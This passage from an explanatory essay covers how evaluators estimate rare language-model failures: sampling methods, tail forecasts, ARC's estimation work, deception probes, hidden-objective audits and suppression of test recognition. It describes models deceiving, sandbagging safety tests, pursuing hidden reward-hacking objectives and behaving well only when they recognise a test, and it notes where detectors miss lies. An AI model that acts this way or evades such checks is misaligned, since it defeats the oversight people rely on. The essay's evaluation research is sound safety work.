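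The savings may also depend on the task. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples, the method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. However, the version of the model that was meant to be less safe responded harmfully to the disinformation request in only 2.3% of samples, compared with 2.6% for the original. The method relies on that version failing more often, so the poor results may reflect the settings more than the method itself.

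Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. Their software pauses many responses partway through and sorts them into groups. It copies responses in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Early in a response, when the text reveals little about how it will end, the software groups responses by their activations. Later, it groups them by the judge's score. On the three categories, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%.

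They also tested a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about 12 times in a million. The best version of their method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that used only the judge's score was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, which suggests the early activations contain information about how a response will end. Judging by the spread of the estimates, Angell and colleagues' method also did worse than ordinary sampling on this prompt. An evaluator with a new model should therefore not rely on a tenfold gain in efficiency until she has checked the method on prompts where failures are common enough to count directly.

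Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the original model's token scores with those of a less safe version in different proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original. If blends that are 70%, 80% and 90% original comply on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of runs, they would predict 0.01% for the original.

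Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on requests with which Qwen 3 4B had not complied in 100 runs, and tried to pick out those with which it would comply at least once in 100,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, but a method can do that well and still give percentages that are all ten times too high. They also warn that the straight-line trend is an empirical observation and may not hold in other settings.

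### From one prompt to many users

Even an exact query-level chance can be a poor guide to deployment, because users word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases were not meant to get around the safety training, but they often changed the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest paraphrase.

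Suppose the evaluator thinks a user is equally likely to choose any of these 26 wordings. Her credence that the response will be harmful should then be at least 0.28/26, or about 1%, even if the other 25 wordings never produce a harmful response. Even a precise estimate based on the original wording alone would have been too low by a factor of more than 80,000.

The evaluator can do better by estimating the chance of failure for many queries and studying how it varies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* focuses on the riskiest queries because they often account for much of the danger. Let Q(n) be the chance of failure that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

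For example, if Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have a failure chance of roughly 1.7%. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test, so it is sensitive to which queries the test happened to include.

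When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. To turn this into a rough likelihood ratio, suppose the forecast is 0.001 and the evaluator fears that the true figure is 0.1. If forecasts are equally reliable at both levels, the probability of a forecast within a factor of ten of 0.001 is about 86% if the true figure is 0.001, and at most 14% if it is 0.1. The forecast therefore favours the lower figure by at least 6 to 1. This is useful evidence, but an evaluator who began with a strong suspicion could still think the higher figure more likely.

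Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specified harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate quickly from the model's scores. Estimating the chance of *any* harmful answer takes many more samples, and Angell and colleagues offer their method partly to reduce that number. They tested the combination by using 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate.

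In both studies, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, so the error rates apply in deployment only if users keep sending the same mix of queries. If they do, the forecast should change the evaluator's credence that at least one user will encounter a failure, but it need not change her estimate of the average failure rate much, because one very risky query in 100,000 adds little to the average.

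### Estimating failures without finding one

Everything so far depends on finding failures, either in the model itself or in a less safe relative. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even if nobody can produce an example. A model that was only pretending to be safe might reveal this so rarely that no practical number of tests would catch it, but it would still be more likely to cause a catastrophe than a safe model.

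Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the approach with a program that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. Suppose researchers find an internal feature responsible for each of these 20 ways, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

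The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features activate independently. If one input in a million activated all 20, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁶. An evaluator who understood the weights completely would still not know whether users send such inputs.

The first experiments, in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), used small models with one, two and four layers, and always took the most likely next token. Whether a model produced a chosen target token therefore depended only on the input, which was drawn at random. The targets had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

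One approach searched for inputs that produced the target and corrected for the search, as in importance sampling. The other, activation extrapolation, did not need to find such inputs. Its better version split the activations on each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 real inputs, this would give about 4 billion artificial combinations, some of which might produce the target even if none of the real inputs did.

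Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs worked better. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation because it is sometimes easy to estimate an output's probability even when nobody can find an input that produces it. A good cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of that code's probability.

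Extrapolation can go wrong because parts that are uncorrelated may still depend on each other. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this mainly leads to overestimates of how likely rare events are. Overestimates err on the side of caution, but they could lead an evaluator to spend her time on the wrong model.

The Alignment Research Center then turned to simpler networks. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new and more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding what a network will output. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, describes the underlying conjecture that a method that works from the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

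Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have shown in one setting how to estimate a neural network's average output without running any input through it. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights and random inputs. Their method starts with a description of the inputs' distribution, including their averages, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates from the weights how each layer changes this description.

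For networks with four hidden layers, the method's typical error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. A sample of that many runs would almost always miss such events. The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at estimating average outputs.

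Nobody has yet extended these results to a trained language model. Training gives the weights structure that present methods ignore, and real prompts do not follow a simple formula. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes recording this structure as it forms during training and learning about users' inputs from samples. It argues that sampling inputs is safer than sampling the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. But the post concedes that the center's researchers do not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure, and says that continued failure here "will be a huge red flag".

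Critics doubt that the method could handle a realistic case, such as estimating the probability that a chatbot ends a long response with a particular threat. A response can arrive at the same threat by a huge number of routes, each of them unlikely, and if the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. Defenders reply that a rough estimate may be enough to distinguish deliberate misbehaviour from accidents. This may be true, but nobody has tested the method on models that misbehave deliberately and models that misbehave by accident, so its error rates are unknown and an evaluator can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Until someone does that test, the method's results should not change an evaluator's credence about any deployed model.

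### Reading a run for signs of deception

The best-known tool for getting evidence about a particular run is a probe, a simple detector that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them in more realistic scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

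At the reported rates, a signal from the probe has a likelihood ratio between 95 and 99, about the same as the detector that raised the evaluator's credence from 0.1% to 8.3%. But the 1% false alarm rate comes from conversations unrelated to deception. Honest responses about fraud, secrets or role-play might set off the probe more often. If it signalled on 10% of the honest responses in some deployment, the ratio would fall below 10, and a signal would raise a credence of 0.1% to only about 1%.

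The probe is also designed to detect deception, and a model can fail without deceiving anyone, for example by openly giving dangerous instructions. If half of the failures involved deception, and the probe signalled on the others no more often than on ordinary chat, it would catch about half of all failures, and the ratio for a signal would be about 48.

Later tests make it look less reassuring when a probe flags nothing. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collected more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four models and found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially where a reader could not identify the lie from the transcript alone. An evaluator most needs a detector in those cases. If a probe that catches 95% of failures flags nothing, a 0.1% credence in failure drops to about 0.005%, but if the probe catches only 30%, the credence drops only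 to about 0.07%.

Evaluators also can't easily tell which of these figures applies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that states a falsehood because it was instructed to play a liar may differ internally from one that misleads its user for reasons of its own, so error rates measured on the first might not apply to the second. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider their own probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

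An evaluator can improve on these published figures by measuring false alarms on her own traffic, since almost all of it will be honest. She cannot measure missed deceptions this way, so she should trust her estimate of how much an alarm would change her credence more than her estimate of how much the absence of one would change it.

As the detection rate goes from 30% to 95%, the likelihood ratio for a signal changes by a factor of about three, but the ratio for no signal changes by a factor of about 14.

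### Looking for a hidden objective

Finding a disposition that never appears in tests requires a different kind of investigation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores responses during training, even where those scores were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

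The evaluator discussed earlier had a 5% credence that a model would sabotage its work if it controlled a power grid. Watching 10,000 clean runs did not change that credence, but an audit could. If audits have succeeded in three out of three attempts, a uniform prior over their detection rate gives an expected rate of 4/5. If an audit then finds nothing, and audits never raise false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 and her credence should fall from 5% to about 1%.

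That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers had deliberately put the objective in the model, and traces of it remained in training data that the successful teams could search. A disposition that arose by accident might leave no traces there. The experiment also cannot show how much of the success was due to interpretability, because the teams combined it with data searches and ordinary behavioural tests.

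A positive finding is harder to weigh, because the auditors' success on a model with a hidden objective does not measure how often they would report one in a model without any. If they did so in one out of ten audits of such models, the ratio would be 8, and her credence should rise from 5% to about 30%. If they did so in half of them, it should rise only to about 8%. She can also use a specific report to design new tests. If the model then behaves as the auditors predicted, she has behavioural evidence that she could not have known to look for before the report.

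### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes how researchers checked for this by suppressing internal representations associated with recognising an artificial scenario and running the tests again. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests.

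This is evidence about the deployment-level failure rate, because it bears on whether a good test score will carry over to deployment. The failure rate under suppression is not an estimate of that rate, since nobody will deploy the altered model. The alteration may also cause failures unrelated to recognising tests.

Suppose the evaluator has a 20% credence that a model scores well mainly because it recognises tests. If it does, she thinks suppression has only a 60% chance of producing more failures, since the researchers might have suppressed the wrong thing. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 20% chance that suppression will produce more failures through general disruption. An increase in failures then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise her credence to 43%. No increase should lower it to 11%.

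The researchers can make the result more informative by also making random changes of the same strength. If these don't change the model's behaviour, general disruption is a less likely explanation. If this lowers the 20% figure to 2%, an increase in failures would have a likelihood ratio of 30, and her credence should rise to 88%.

Even if suppressing a model's recognition of tests did not increase its failures, an evaluator would still have another reason for doubt. The model could behave well in tests and badly in use without ever recognising a test, because its training did not cover the situations that users put it in. Suppression would not reveal this, but testing the model in a wider range of situations might.
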